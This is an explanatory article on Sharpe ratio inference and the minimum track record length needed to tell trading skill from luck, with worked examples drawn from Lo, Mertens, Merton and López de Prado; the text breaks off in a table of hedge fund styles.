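# How long a trading record must be to tell skill from luck

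## What a trading record measures and what luck can do

A trading record is the series of gains and losses a trader has made over time. Investors use such records to decide whom to trust with money, most often by looking at the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return by a measure of how widely the returns varied. In *Sharpe Ratio Inference*, López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd (2026) call it the dominant metric for evaluating investment skill, but they think most of the conclusions people draw from it are badly founded. Much of the difficulty comes from the size of ordinary market movements. Someone who picks stocks by rolling dice will have good years, and two or three in a row look much like skill. Statistical theory offers a way to calculate how long a record must be before luck becomes a poor explanation for it, and the arithmetic is the same for a fund manager, a private investor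 and an automated trading program.

### Return, volatility and the Sharpe ratio

The return over a period is the gain or loss as a percentage of the money invested at the start. A portfolio that grows from $100 to $103 in a month has returned 3%. Part of that return was available without a trader, because the same money could have earned interest in short-term government bills at almost no risk. The excess return is the return minus this risk-free rate. If bills paid 0.3% that month, the excess return was 2.7%.

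Volatility is the standard deviation of the returns, roughly their typical distance from their own average. A trader whose monthly excess returns average 0.6% with a standard deviation of 3% will see about two months in three fall between −2.4% and +3.6%, provided the returns follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. The Sharpe ratio divides the first number by the second:

Sharpe ratio = average excess return ÷ standard deviation of excess returns

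This trader's Sharpe ratio is 0.6 ÷ 3, or 0.2 per month. The economist William Sharpe proposed the measure for mutual funds in 1966 as the "reward-to-variability" ratio (Pav, 2021, *Notes on the Sharpe ratio*). Dividing by volatility removes the effect of position size. Sharpe explains in his lecture slides, *Mutual Fund Performance Measures, Factor Models, and Fund Style and Selection*, that a trader who doubles every position doubles both the average gain and its standard deviation, which leaves the ratio unchanged. Borrowing to take larger positions can therefore raise a trader's return, but it does not by itself raise the Sharpe ratio.

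In a 1994 article, Sharpe widened the definition to allow any suitable benchmark in place of the risk-free rate. Many practitioners call the wider version the information ratio. In *The Sharpe Ratio*, Gundersen reserves Sharpe's name for the 1966 form, which is also the more common usage.

A monthly Sharpe ratio must be converted before it can be compared with a yearly one. Over twelve months, the average excess return adds up to twelve times the monthly figure, but good and bad months partly cancel, so the standard deviation grows only by a factor of √12, about 3.46. The ratio therefore grows by a factor of 12 ÷ √12, or √12. The trader above, at 0.2 per month, has a yearly ratio of 0.69. For daily returns the multiplier is √252, because a year usually has 252 trading days, so a daily ratio of 0.05 becomes a yearly one of 0.79. *Testing Sharpe ratio* (Benhamou, Saltiel and colleagues, 2019)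 adds a version for people who do not trade every day, in which the multiplier is √(d ÷ y), where d is the number of returns and y is the fraction of a year they cover.

The conversion assumes that returns are independent, so one month's return doesn't help predict the next. If good months tend to follow good months, good and bad months offset each other less within a year. Yearly volatility is then higher than the rule implies, and the converted ratio is too high. Pav estimates that the ratio is inflated by roughly 10% when the correlation between successive returns is 0.1.

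*Week 10*, a set of course slides on backtesting, puts the yearly Sharpe ratio of the US stock market since 1963 at about 0.40. By that standard a ratio of 1 is high, since anyone who sustained it would earn two and a half times as much per unit of volatility as the market did.

### The measured ratio and the true one

A Sharpe ratio computed from a finite record is a measured ratio. The true ratio is the value the measured one would settle on if the trader could go on forever in the same way under the same conditions, so nobody ever observes it. A fair coin has a true share of heads of one half, yet ten tosses often produce six or seven heads, and a year of trading is a similarly small sample. Sharpe conceded in 1966 that predictions of return and volatility would be ideal, but he saw no satisfactory way to obtain them and used historical values instead.

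How the returns came about also matters. A track record consists of returns that a trader earned in real time, making each decision before the outcome existed. A backtest consists of returns that a strategy would have earned on past data. The course notes *Backtesting and Validation* describe a typical case, in which a researcher has twenty years of monthly stock returns and a rule for buying recent winners, but is unsure how far back the rule should look, how many of the latest months to skip, how to weight the stocks and how long to hold them. The researcher tries dozens of combinations and reports the best, which has a Sharpe ratio of 1.8. A live trader gets one attempt at each month, but a researcher can rerun the same twenty years until something works, and the best of many useless rules will usually look good. Twenty years of backtest is therefore much weaker evidence than twenty years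 of track record, even when the Sharpe ratios are identical.

### Testing a record against luck

Statisticians test for skill by starting with a null hypothesis, here that the trader's true Sharpe ratio is zero or less and any profit came from chance. They then calculate the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a record at least as good as the trader's. O'Connor (2024), in *Revisiting Hypothesis Testing with the Sharpe Ratio*, compares a lucky record to a fair coin that comes up heads six times in ten. A fair coin gives six or more heads in ten tosses 38% of the time, so the p-value is 38%, which is too high to conclude that the coin is biased.

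The analyst chooses a cutoff in advance, commonly 5%, which corresponds to a confidence level of 95%, and rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below it. The cutoff is also the false alarm rate, so at 5%, one in twenty traders whose true ratio is exactly zero will pass the test. The test is usually one-sided because an investor wants to know only whether the true ratio is above zero. A two-sided test counts extreme results in both directions, which doubles the p-value, so a record that passes a one-sided test can fail a two-sided one.

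To get from a Sharpe ratio to a p-value takes one intermediate figure, the t-statistic, which is the average excess return divided by its own margin of error. That margin is the standard deviation of the returns divided by the square root of their number, n. It follows that the t-statistic equals the Sharpe ratio per period multiplied by √n. Pav calls this connection remarkable and thinks that most practitioners are unaware of it. With monthly data, n is twelve times the number of years, and the factor √12 is exactly the one that turns a monthly ratio into a yearly one. What remains is a rule short enough to remember:

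t ≈ yearly Sharpe ratio × √(number of years)

A trader with no skill has an expected excess return of zero but can still finish the first year with a Sharpe ratio of 1 by luck. At a volatility of 10% a year, that means beating government bills by ten percentage points. The t-statistic is 1 × √1 = 1, and a normally distributed quantity is at least one standard deviation above its average about 16% of the time, so roughly one unskilled trader in six will do this well or better in a first year. (With only twelve monthly returns, the exact figure is nearer 17%.) For a ratio of 1 over three years, the t-statistic is √3, or 1.73, and the chance of an unskilled trader doing this well or better drops to about 4%.

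The same calculation for other ratios and other lengths gives the chance that a trader without skill shows at least the ratio at the head of each column, assuming independent and normally distributed returns:

| Length of record | Sharpe ratio 0.5 | Sharpe ratio 1 | Sharpe ratio 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 40% | 31% | 16% |
| 1 year | 31% | 16% | 2.3% |
| 3 years | 19% | 4% | 0.03% |
| 5 years | 13% | 1.3% | under 0.001% |
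| 10 years | 6% | 0.08% | under 0.001% |

Over three months, a Sharpe ratio of 2, which most investors would find very impressive, is as easy to reach by luck as a ratio of 1 over a year. The t-statistic grows with the square root of time, so a trader with half the Sharpe ratio needs a record four times as long to reach the same t-statistic. Even a ratio of 0.5 over ten years narrowly misses the 5% cutoff. A trader with no skill has about a one in ten chance of matching the stock market's ratio of 0.40 over the same period.

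The 4% in the example is the chance that a trader with no skill would produce such a record, but people often misread it as the chance that a trader with such a record has no skill. That second chance also depends on how common skilled traders are. López de Prado and colleagues count this confusion among five recurring errors in the use of the Sharpe ratio. Benhamou and colleagues call the p-value the "luck percentage" and its complement the "skill percentage". The three-year record above would then score 96% for skill, and a reader who took that label literally would be making the same mistake. A high p-value may mean that the trader has no skill, or only that the record is still too short to reveal it.

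### The shape of returns: skewness and kurtosis

The percentages above assume normally distributed returns, but real returns often aren't. A histogram of normally distributed monthly returns is symmetrical and bell-shaped. Skewness measures how lopsided the histogram is. It is negative when a trader has many mildly good months and a few very bad ones, like an insurer that collects premiums every month and occasionally pays for a fire. Kurtosis measures how much of the spread in returns comes from extreme months, good or bad. High kurtosis, or "fat tails", goes with long quiet stretches and occasional months of very large gains or losses.

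Skewness and kurtosis both use each return's distance from the average, measured in standard deviations. Skewness is the average of the cubes of those distances, and kurtosis is the average of their fourth powers. Cubing keeps the minus sign of below-average returns, so large losses pull skewness down. The fourth power makes every distance positive and gives much more weight to the largest ones. A normal distribution has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. Many authors, including Pav, subtract the 3 and call the result excess kurtosis, which is 0 for normal returns.

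The Sharpe ratio doesn't account for skewness, as two invented traders show. One gains 1% in nine months out of ten and loses 4% in the tenth. The other breaks even in nine months out of ten and gains 5% in the tenth. Both average 0.5% a month with a standard deviation of 1.5%, so both have a true Sharpe ratio of 0.33 per month. Both also have a kurtosis of about 8, but the first trader's skewness is −2.7 and the second's is +2.7. If the bad months come at random, the first trader has a 53% chance of having none in any given six months, and a record without one will greatly overstate what an investor can expect.

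### Skill, beta and alpha

In this literature, a trader has "skill" if their expected return exceeds that of a chosen benchmark, whether or not it comes from insight or effort. Whether a trader counts as skilled therefore depends heavily on the benchmark. Measured against government bills, a person who buys and holds an index fund has a true Sharpe ratio of about 0.40, if the future resembles the past, and with enough years will pass any test for skill. An investor can get that return for almost nothing, so a more useful benchmark is whatever the investor could have earned without the trader.

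Beta and alpha separate the two parts. Beta is the exposure to the market: a portfolio with a beta of 1.2 tends to gain 12% when the market gains 10%, and to lose 12% when the market loses 10%, with all returns counted in excess of the risk-free rate. Alpha is the average return left over once the analyst has taken the market's contribution away:

excess return = alpha + beta × market's excess return + random remainder

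If a trader with a beta of 1.2 beats bills by 12% in a year when the market beats them by 10%, the trader's alpha is zero. The two extra points come from taking more market risk rather than from talent, and the trader would have lost two extra points if the market had trailed bills by 10%. Jensen (1968) evaluated 115 mutual funds on this principle, defining a manager's predictive ability as earning more than one would expect given the riskiness of the portfolio.

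Returns from exposures other than the market are also worth removing. Mechanical rules such as buying cheap stocks or recent winners have earned returns of their own over long periods. The *Week 10* slides give yearly Sharpe ratios of about 0.30 for cheap stocks and, before 2000, 0.50 to 0.80 for recent winners. Sharpe's slides therefore add a term to the equation for each asset class or style and treat only the remainder as the manager's selection. Sharpe also ranked US equity funds for 1994–1996 by several measures. The ranking by ordinary Sharpe ratio and the ranking by the Sharpe ratio of selection returns alone had a correlation of 0.74, so the measures are related, but many funds could still change places.

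The same t-statistic rule applies, with alpha in place of the excess return and the volatility of the remainder in place of total volatility. A manager with an alpha of 2% a year and a remainder with 5% annual volatility has a ratio of 0.4. After nine years the t-statistic is only 1.2, and a manager with no alpha would do at least as well about 12% of the time.

These calculations take the length of the record as given and measure how surprising the result is. Bailey and López de Prado's *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier* solves for the length instead. It calculates how long the record must be, given a measured Sharpe ratio, a benchmark and a chosen confidence level, and allows for skewness and kurtosis in the returns.

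## How precisely a Sharpe ratio can be measured

Working out how long a record must be requires the standard error of the Sharpe ratio, the typical distance between the measured ratio and the true one. The ratio is calculated from an average return and a volatility, and it takes a much longer record to estimate the average well than to estimate the volatility.

### Why daily data helps so little

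Merton (1980), in *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market*, pointed out that the precision of an average return depends only on how much calendar time the record covers, so reading the account balance more often does not improve it. Merton uses logarithmic returns, which add up exactly over time. The intermediate balances cancel out in the sum, so the average yearly return over three years is the logarithm of the final balance minus the logarithm of the opening balance, divided by three.

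Volatility behaves differently. Suppose a record covers Y years with m returns a year, so that n = mY returns in all, and let σ be the yearly volatility. If the returns are independent and normal, each has a variance of σ²/m, and two lines of algebra give the precision of both ingredients:

variance of the average yearly return = m² × (σ²/m) ÷ (mY) = σ²/Y

variance of the measured σ² ≈ m² × 2(σ²/m)² ÷ (mY) = 2σ⁴/(mY)

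The factor m² converts per-period figures into yearly ones. In the first line m drops out, so only the number of years matters. It stays in the denominator of the second line, so more frequent data keeps improving the estimate. Merton calculates that yearly data gives a standard error for the variance about nineteen times as large as daily data from the same years does.

For a trader with a volatility of 10% a year and three years of daily returns, the standard error of the volatility is about 0.26 percentage points, while that of the average annual return is 5.8 points. Using monthly returns instead would raise the standard error of the volatility to 1.2 points but leave that of the average return at 5.8.

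Even a long record gives an imprecise estimate of the average return. By Merton's figures, the US stock market had a volatility of 20.4% a year between 1926 and 1978, which leaves a standard error of 2.8 percentage points on its average yearly return after 52 years. Merton added that neither the average nor the volatility stays constant for nearly that long. He thought that over shorter periods, when both might be constant, daily data could give a reasonable estimate of volatility, but direct estimates of the expected return would be "almost useless".

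### The standard error for normal returns

Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, carried this reasoning over to the ratio itself. For independent, normally distributed returns, with SR measured per period,

standard error = √((1 + SR²/2) ÷ n)

The 1 comes from uncertainty about the average return and the SR²/2 from uncertainty about the volatility. In *Sharpe Ratio Practice Note*, Deng, Dulaney and McCann (2012) derive both terms from the effects of small errors in the average and the volatility. A given error in the average return changes the ratio by the same amount whatever the ratio's size, while an error in the volatility changes it in proportion to the ratio's size. If the true ratio is zero, an error in the volatility has no effect, because zero divided by any volatility is still zero.

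Multiplying by √m turns this into a yearly figure. With SR now the yearly ratio,

yearly standard error = √((1 + SR²/2m) ÷ Y)

For a ratio of 1 over three years of daily returns, m is 252 and the standard error is √((1 + 1/504) ÷ 3), or 0.58. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from −0.13 to 2.13. Because the interval is two-sided, it includes zero even though the same record passed the one-sided test at 4%.

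Daily sampling makes the volatility term almost disappear. *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (2026) treats a daily ratio of 0.16, or about 2.5 a year, as close to the most one should expect from a strategy, and even there SR²/2 adds only about 1.3% to the variance. The term matters more with infrequent returns and high ratios, as the standard errors for a three-year record show:

| Returns recorded | Yearly ratio 1 | Yearly ratio 2 | Yearly ratio 3 |
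|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Monthly | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Daily | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Sampling more often cannot bring these figures below 1/√3, or 0.577. For most purposes, 1/√Y is therefore a good approximation, where Y is the length of the record in years. It gives 1 after one year, 0.32 after ten and 0.20 after twenty-five.

A common mistake is to put a yearly ratio into the per-period formula. For a yearly ratio of 1 over three years, this gives a standard error of 0.71 instead of 0.58, and for a ratio of 2 it gives 1.0. Readers can also mistake a monthly ratio for a yearly one. In an example from Deng and colleagues, a monthly ratio of 1, equivalent to 3.46 a year, can be measured to within 0.22 at 95% confidence from ten years of monthly returns. For a yearly ratio of 1, the same amount of data gives a margin of 0.63, nearly three times as wide.

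*Performance Estimation with the Sharpe Ratio* estimates the US stock market's yearly Sharpe ratio from 2011 to 2020 at 1.0, with a 95% interval of 0.37 to 1.64. The decade was exceptionally good, but the interval still includes the market's long-run ratio of about 0.40, so ten years of returns were not enough to show that the market's underlying ratio had risen.

### Lopsided returns and fat tails

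Lo's formula needs two more terms when returns aren't normal. Mertens supplied them in a 2002 comment on Lo's paper, and López de Prado, in *The Sharp Razor*, an early set of slides on track record length, writes the result in this form, again with SR per period:

standard error = √((1 + SR²/2 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 3)/4 × SR²) ÷ n)

For a trader with a positive ratio, negative skewness makes the error larger. A sudden large loss lowers the average return and raises the volatility, both of which lower the measured ratio. A record that happens to contain fewer such losses than usual has a higher average and a lower volatility, so its measured ratio rises for both reasons. With positive skewness, the rare events are large gains, which raise both the average and the volatility, so the two effects partly cancel. Normal returns have no such link. Wright, Yam and Yung note in *A test for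 the equality of multiple Sharpe ratios* that the normal distribution is the only one for which the measured average and standard deviation are independent.

High kurtosis always increases the error, because a few extreme months then determine most of the measured volatility. The kurtosis term contains SR² for the same reason Lo's volatility term does.

The two invented traders from the discussion of skewness both have a true Sharpe ratio of 0.33 a month, or 1.15 a year, and a kurtosis of about 8. Over three years, the standard error of the yearly ratio is 0.83 for the trader who makes small gains and occasionally loses 4%, and 0.32 for the trader who usually breaks even and occasionally gains 5%. Lo's formula would give 0.59 for both.

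The slides apply the correction to a fund with two years of monthly returns and a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.59. Its skewness is −2.4 and its kurtosis is 10.2. Under the normal formula the monthly ratio of 0.46 has a standard error of 0.22, and the p-value against a true ratio of zero is 1.8%. With the extra terms, the standard error is 0.34 and the p-value 8.7%, so the fund no longer passes at 5%. (This calculation evaluates the error at the measured ratio; evaluating it at the benchmark gives a different answer, which matters for the minimum track record length.)

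More frequent data removes the SR²/2 term but not the skewness and kurtosis terms. If daily returns are independent, switching from monthly to daily returns multiplies the skewness and divides the Sharpe ratio by the same factor, so their product doesn't change. The kurtosis term is also unchanged, for the same reason.

The formula is also a large-sample approximation, and it needs more returns to become accurate when tails are fat. *Interval estimation for the Sharpe Ratio when returns are not i.i.d* (De Capitani, 2010) reports earlier simulations in which Lo's formula worked well with 50 normally distributed returns. Without normality, the corrected version needed about 400, and even that was too few when the ratio was high and the tails were fat. Four hundred monthly returns take 33 years to collect. The analyst must also estimate skewness from the record itself, and that estimate will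 understate the risk if the large losses have not yet happened.

### Serial correlation and smoothed prices

All of these formulas assume independent returns. When good months tend to follow good months, each new month partly repeats what the last one revealed, and the record contains less information than its length suggests. If the correlation between neighbouring months is r, between months two apart r², and so on, the variance of the average return is larger than under independence by the factor

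1 + 2(r + r² + r³ + …) = (1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)

At r = 0.2 the factor is 1.5, so a trader needs a record 50% longer for the same precision. At r = 0.5 the factor is 3, so the record must be three times as long.

Serial correlation also inflates the yearly ratio when it is calculated by multiplying the monthly ratio by √12. Lo found that this could overstate a hedge fund's yearly ratio by as much as 65%. A correlation of about 0.5 between neighbouring months would produce an overstatement that large.

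Correlations this high are rare in liquid markets, where traders could profit from them, but they arise easily when a fund holds assets that seldom trade, such as private loans or property. Someone has to estimate the value of these assets each month, and the estimate usually moves only part of the way towards the price a sale would fetch. Suppose a fund's reported return each month is the average of the true returns for that month and the month before. The long-run average return is unaffected, but the reported volatility falls by 29% and the Sharpe ratio rises by 41%. A fund with a true yearly ratio of 0.71 then reports 1.0. After three years, the simple t-statistic is 1.73 and the p-value 4%. Allowing for the correlation lowers the t-statistic to 1.22 and raises the p-value to 11%, the same as if the fund had reported its true returns.

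Stock indexes can have a milder version of the problem. Merton noticed that an index's closing value uses each share's last traded price, which may be hours old, so some of one day's news doesn't reach the index until the next day. In New York Stock Exchange data from 1962 to 1978, he estimated that the variance calculated from daily figures was only about 59% of the true variance. A Sharpe ratio computed from those figures without adjustment would be about 30% too high.

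Some of the literature has treated the Mertens formula as if it covered serially correlated returns and changing volatility, although Mertens had assumed independence. López de Prado concluded in his slides that it does, relying on two later papers. Christie (2005) had derived a standard error with a method suited to dependent returns, and Opdyke (2007) proved that Christie's expression was the same as Mertens's. Deng and colleagues repeated López de Prado's claim in a footnote, and so did Portfolio Optimizer's *The Probabilistic Sharpe Ratio*.

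The claim cannot be right. If a trader has no skill, the true ratio is zero, so every term containing SR vanishes and the Mertens formula gives 1/√n, whatever the correlation. But the error of the ratio is then the error of the average return divided by volatility, which depends on the correlation. De Capitani traced the mistake to Christie, who had used the general method but filled it in with expressions for independent returns. The match with Mertens's result was therefore no surprise, and De Capitani criticises Opdyke for presenting it as a discovery. The correct variance has three more terms: one for correlations between returns at different times, one for correlations between returns and squared returns, and one for correlations between squared returns.

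In *Sharpe Ratio Inference*, López de Prado and colleagues now describe the combination of non-normal and serially correlated returns as a long-standing open problem, which they solve with a closed-form approximation. This amounts to a withdrawal of the claim in the slides, since there would have been nothing left to solve if the Mertens formula had covered the case. skills.sh's *Sharpe Ratio Non-IID Corrections*, a set of instructions for AI coding agents, reproduces the new formula from a March 2026 version of the paper:

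standard error = √((a − b × skewness × SR + c × (kurtosis − 1)/4 × SR²) ÷ n)

a = (1 + r)/(1 − r), b = (1 + r + r²)/(1 − r²), c = (1 + r²)/(1 − r²)

When r = 0, all three factors equal 1 and the formula reduces to the Mertens formula. When r is positive, each factor exceeds 1, and a grows fastest. The paper's worked example takes the two-year fund from the slides and adds a correlation of 0.2 between neighbouring months, which raises the standard error from 0.34 to 0.379 a month. For this fund, skewness and fat tails increase the standard error more than the correlation does. The correlation would matter more for a fund with smoothed prices and fairly symmetrical returns.

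The new formula is easier to use than De Capitani's general expression, which contains infinite sums that an analyst would have to estimate from the data. But the new formula assumes that correlation fades in the pattern r, r², r³. The two-month averaging above doesn't fit that pattern, because neighbouring months have a correlation of 0.5 and all others have none. The correct variance factor in that case is 2, but the formula would give a = 3.

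### Volatility clustering and very heavy tails

Even when returns themselves are uncorrelated, their sizes usually aren't. Markets go through calm and turbulent spells, a pattern called volatility clustering. The standard model of it, GARCH(1,1), sets each day's variance from the day before:

today's variance = constant + α × yesterday's squared surprise + β × yesterday's variance

De Capitani worked out the Sharpe ratio's standard error under this model for symmetric shocks. Volatility clustering makes volatility harder to measure but doesn't change the precision of the average return. With α = 0.1, β = 0.8 and normal shocks, the SR²/2 term in Lo's formula becomes roughly 2.2 × SR². For a daily ratio of 0.05 (0.79 a year), this raises the standard error by about 0.2%. With much fatter-tailed shocks, the increase is still under 2%.

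This result requires the returns to have a finite fourth moment, which means that their kurtosis must settle on some value as the record grows. In the GARCH model, that happens only if (α + β)² + (k − 1)α² is less than 1, where k is the kurtosis of the shocks. The sum is 0.83 in the example, but raising β from 0.80 to 0.89 takes it to 1.0001, which makes the true kurtosis infinite. The kurtosis measured from a record will still be finite, but it will keep rising as larger shocks occur.

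*Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) identifies the general condition behind this. Under the usual theory, errors in the Sharpe ratio are normally distributed and shrink with the square root of n. The paper shows that this holds only if averages of squared returns converge at the same rate. According to KUST Review, the magazine of Khalifa University, where Porcu works, the result divides markets into regimes. When tails are light, analysts can keep the normal theory and correct for persistent volatility. When tails are so heavy that key moments don't exist, they need a different theory, because measured volatility converges more slowly and its errors are no longer normal.

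Long-lasting swings in volatility also make the Sharpe ratio harder to measure. *Estimation errors of the Sharpe ratio for long-memory stochastic volatility models* (2006) considers markets in which the effect of a turbulent period fades very slowly and never quite disappears. The errors are still normally distributed, but they shrink more slowly than 1/√n. In a long enough record, uncertainty about volatility outweighs uncertainty about the average, the reverse of Merton's situation.

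For records of a few years, Merton's problem, uncertainty about the average return, still seems larger than the error from mismeasuring volatility. If the measured volatility were 20% too low, a ratio of 1 would appear as 1.25, but uncertainty about the average return gives a range of −0.13 to 2.13 after three years. Over decades, changes in volatility start to matter. The US market's volatility was 27.9% a year from 1926 to 1946 and 13.8% from then until 1978. Merton's ordinary estimate of the market's ratio for the whole period was 0.114 a month, or 0.39 a year. Giving turbulent periods less weight raised the estimate to 0.187 a month, or 0.65 a year. Leaving out the four years from 1930 to 1934 changed the ordinary estimate by a third.

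De Capitani also tested confidence intervals in simulated GARCH markets, using the Newey–West estimator, a general method that estimates the necessary correlations from the record. At a daily ratio of 0.05, intervals meant to contain the true ratio 95% of the time did so only 84% to 86% of the time with 50 returns, but about 94% with 800, roughly three years of trading days. At a daily ratio of 0.5, far above anything a real trader could sustain, even 1,600 returns gave only 90% to 93%. Three years of daily returns are therefore enough to make the interval nearly the right width, but it still spans more than two units of annualized Sharpe ratio.

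### More independent bets

Since the standard error stays near 1/√Y however a trader records the returns, what shortens the wait is a higher true ratio. One way to get it is to make more independent bets. Richard Grinold described the relationship in 1989 in what he called the fundamental law of active management:

yearly ratio = skill per bet × √(number of independent bets a year)

Grinold measured skill as the correlation between a manager's forecasts and the outcomes. When this correlation is small, it nearly equals the average gain on a bet divided by the standard deviation of the bet's outcome. The square root of the number of bets appears for the same reason that a monthly ratio is multiplied by √12 to get a yearly one.

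Suppose a trader's skill per bet is 0.05, which with normally distributed outcomes means winning about 52% of the time. With 100 independent bets a year, the yearly ratio is 0.5, and it takes 16 years for the ratio to be two standard errors above zero. With 400 bets a year the ratio is 1 and it takes four years, and with 1,600 bets the ratio is 2 and it takes one year. In each case the trader has to make 1,600 bets, so a fast trader can produce evidence of skill much sooner than an equally skilled slow one. This doesn't contradict Merton, because valuing the same portfolio more often produces more data points without adding new decisions.

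Trading costs reduce the advantage, since the trader pays them on every bet. If costs lower the skill per bet from 0.05 to 0.03, then 400 bets a year give a Sharpe ratio of 0.6, and the record needed grows from four years to eleven.

Correlation between bets is often a bigger obstacle. Someone who buys forty technology stocks on the same day has made forty trades, but a single piece of news about the industry can decide most of them. If every pair of N bets has a correlation of c, the variance of their total is 1 + (N − 1)c times what it would be for independent bets. With 400 bets and a correlation of just 0.02, that factor is about 9. The 400 bets are equivalent to about 45 independent ones, so the yearly ratio falls from 1 to 0.33 and the record needed lengthens from four years to 36. Placing more bets of the same kind barely helps, because at that correlation any number of them is equivalent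 to at most 50 independent bets, which limits the yearly ratio to about 0.35.

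## The minimum track record length

A standard error shows how far a measured Sharpe ratio may lie from the true one, given the length of the record. An investor who sees a good ratio often needs the reverse calculation, which shows how many months of it are enough. In 2012, Bailey and López de Prado turned the standard error into a probability, which they named the probabilistic Sharpe ratio (PSR). They then set that probability to a chosen level and solved for the number of returns, which gives the minimum track record length (MinTRL).

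### The probabilistic Sharpe ratio

The investor first picks a benchmark ratio, written SR*. A benchmark of zero is enough to test for any skill at all, while an investor who could simply hold the stock market might choose its long-run ratio of about 0.40 a year. The next step is to count how many standard errors separate the measured ratio from the benchmark. The PSR is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below that count:

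PSR = Φ[(SR − SR*) × √(n − 1) ÷ √V]

V = 1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1)/4 × SR²

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50%, 1.645 into 95% and 2.326 into 99%. SR is the measured ratio, n is the number of returns, and V is the Mertens expression, shortened by combining SR²/2 and (kurtosis − 3)/4 × SR² into (kurtosis − 1)/4 × SR². With normal returns the kurtosis is 3 and V is Lo's 1 + SR²/2.

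Both ratios must be per period, using the same periods that n counts. They don't need to be annualized, which helps with strategies that trade irregularly. Bailey and López de Prado had in mind weekly strategies that may go a month without a trade, for which analysts disagree on how to annualize the ratio.

The PSR is one minus the p-value, as Portfolio Optimizer points out. A PSR of 0.95 means that a trader whose true ratio only equalled the benchmark would do at least this well 5% of the time. López de Prado describes the PSR more loosely in his slides, as the probability that the ratio beats the benchmark. A PSR of 0.95 doesn't mean that the trader has a 95% chance of being skilled, for the reason already given about p-values.

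### Solving for the length

To pass at 95% confidence, a record needs a PSR of at least 0.95, so the expression in square brackets must reach 1.645. Call that cutoff z:

(SR − SR*) × √(n − 1) ÷ √V ≥ z

Multiplying both sides by √V, dividing by the gap between the ratios and squaring leaves n − 1 on its own. Moving the 1 across gives the formula:

MinTRL = 1 + V × (z ÷ (SR − SR*))²

The formula starts with 1 only because the PSR uses n − 1 rather than n. Portfolio Optimizer uses n throughout, so its version has no 1, and the two answers differ by a single day or month. The formula applies only when the measured ratio is above the benchmark. If the measured ratio stays at 0.4, no record is long enough to show that the true ratio exceeds 0.5.

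Take a trader with daily returns and a yearly ratio of 1, tested against zero. The daily ratio is 1 ÷ √252, or 0.063. The squared term is then (1.645 ÷ 0.063)², about 682, and V is only 1.002 because the daily ratio is so small. The answer is 684 trading days, or 2.7 years. For daily, roughly normal returns at 95% confidence, the whole formula shrinks to a rule that uses yearly ratios:

years needed ≈ 2.7 ÷ (measured ratio − benchmark)²

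López de Prado's slides tabulate the full formula for many pairs of ratios. A selection, in years at 95% confidence:

| Measured ratio and benchmark (yearly) | Daily returns, normal | Monthly returns, normal | Monthly returns, skewness −0.72, kurtosis 5.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 against 0 | 10.83 | 11.02 | 12.30 |
| 1 against 0 | 2.71 | 2.90 | 3.62 |
| 2 against 0 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 1.31 |
| 3 against 0 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
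| 1 against 0.5 | 10.85 | 11.36 | 14.23 |
| 2 against 1 | 2.73 | 3.24 | 4.99 |
| 3 against 2 | 2.76 | 3.80 | 6.90 |

The gap between the two ratios has by far the largest effect, because it is squared. Halving it makes the required record four times as long. At 95% confidence, a trader with a measured ratio of 1 needs a record of under three years to show that the true ratio is above zero, but nearly eleven years to show that it is above 0.5. Raising the confidence level to 99% increases z from 1.645 to 2.326, which doubles the required length.

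Skewness and kurtosis affect the required record length through V. When the measured ratio is positive, negative skewness lengthens the required record and positive skewness shortens it. High kurtosis always lengthens it. Both effects grow with the measured ratio. In the table, the lopsided returns add 12% to the monthly requirement at a ratio of 0.5 and 68% at a ratio of 3, both against a benchmark of zero.

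In the row for 2 against 1, about half a year of the difference between 2.73 and 4.99 years comes from monthly reporting rather than the shape of the returns. If the trader with lopsided returns reported daily and the days were independent, the requirement would fall from 4.99 years to about 4.5.

People often read MinTRL as a waiting time, which is right only if the ratio, skewness and kurtosis all stay as they are until the record is long enough. The manual for *MinTrackRecord*, a function in the statistical language R, calls this the main assumption. Portfolio Optimizer applied MinTRL to a Bitcoin trading rule published by PlanB, an anonymous writer on cryptocurrency. The rule had 136 monthly returns and a yearly ratio of about 1. Showing that the true ratio exceeded 0.75 would take about 184 months, so Portfolio Optimizer concluded that four more years of returns were necessary. That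 holds only if the next four years look like the past eleven. In practice the measured ratio changes with every new month, and a trader whose true ratio is exactly 1 has only about an even chance of passing after 2.7 years.

### A fund with two years of returns

The slides' main example is the two-year fund from the discussion of standard errors. Its 24 monthly returns averaged 3.6% with a standard deviation of 7.9%, which gives a ratio of 0.458 a month or 1.59 a year. The skewness was −2.448 and the kurtosis 10.164. Many investors would be satisfied with that ratio over two years.

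Putting these figures into the formula gives

V = 1 + 2.448 × 0.458 + (9.164 ÷ 4) × 0.458² = 1 + 1.12 + 0.48 = 2.60

The measured ratio is therefore 1.36 standard errors above zero (0.458 × √23 ÷ √2.60), which gives a PSR of 0.913. This is below 0.95, so the fund fails the test at 95% confidence, consistent with the p-value of 8.7% found earlier.

The minimum length is 1 + 2.60 × (1.645 ÷ 0.458)², or 34.6 months. Each unit of V adds 12.9 months. Uncertainty about the average return accounts for 12.9 months, skewness for 14.5 and kurtosis for 6.2. If the fund's statistics stayed the same for another year, its PSR would reach 0.953 and it would pass.

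López de Prado used the example to argue that a longer record can make up for badly shaped returns. He thought the fund's high ratio had some meaning, but that two years were too few to support it. A stricter benchmark would require a much longer record. By the same formula, it would take 61 months to show that the fund's true ratio exceeds the stock market's 0.40 a year.

### Hedge fund styles from 2000 to 2011

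Bailey and López de Prado also applied the method to the indexes of Hedge Fund Research, a company that averages the returns of hedge funds by style. The records ran from January 2000 to May 2011. Of 32 different indexes in the slides, 28 passed at 95% against a benchmark of zero, but only nine passed against a yearly benchmark of 0.5:

| Style | Measured yearly ratio | PSR against 0.5 | Years needed against 0 | Years needed against 0.5 |
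|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asset-backed bonds | 2.28 | 1.000 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
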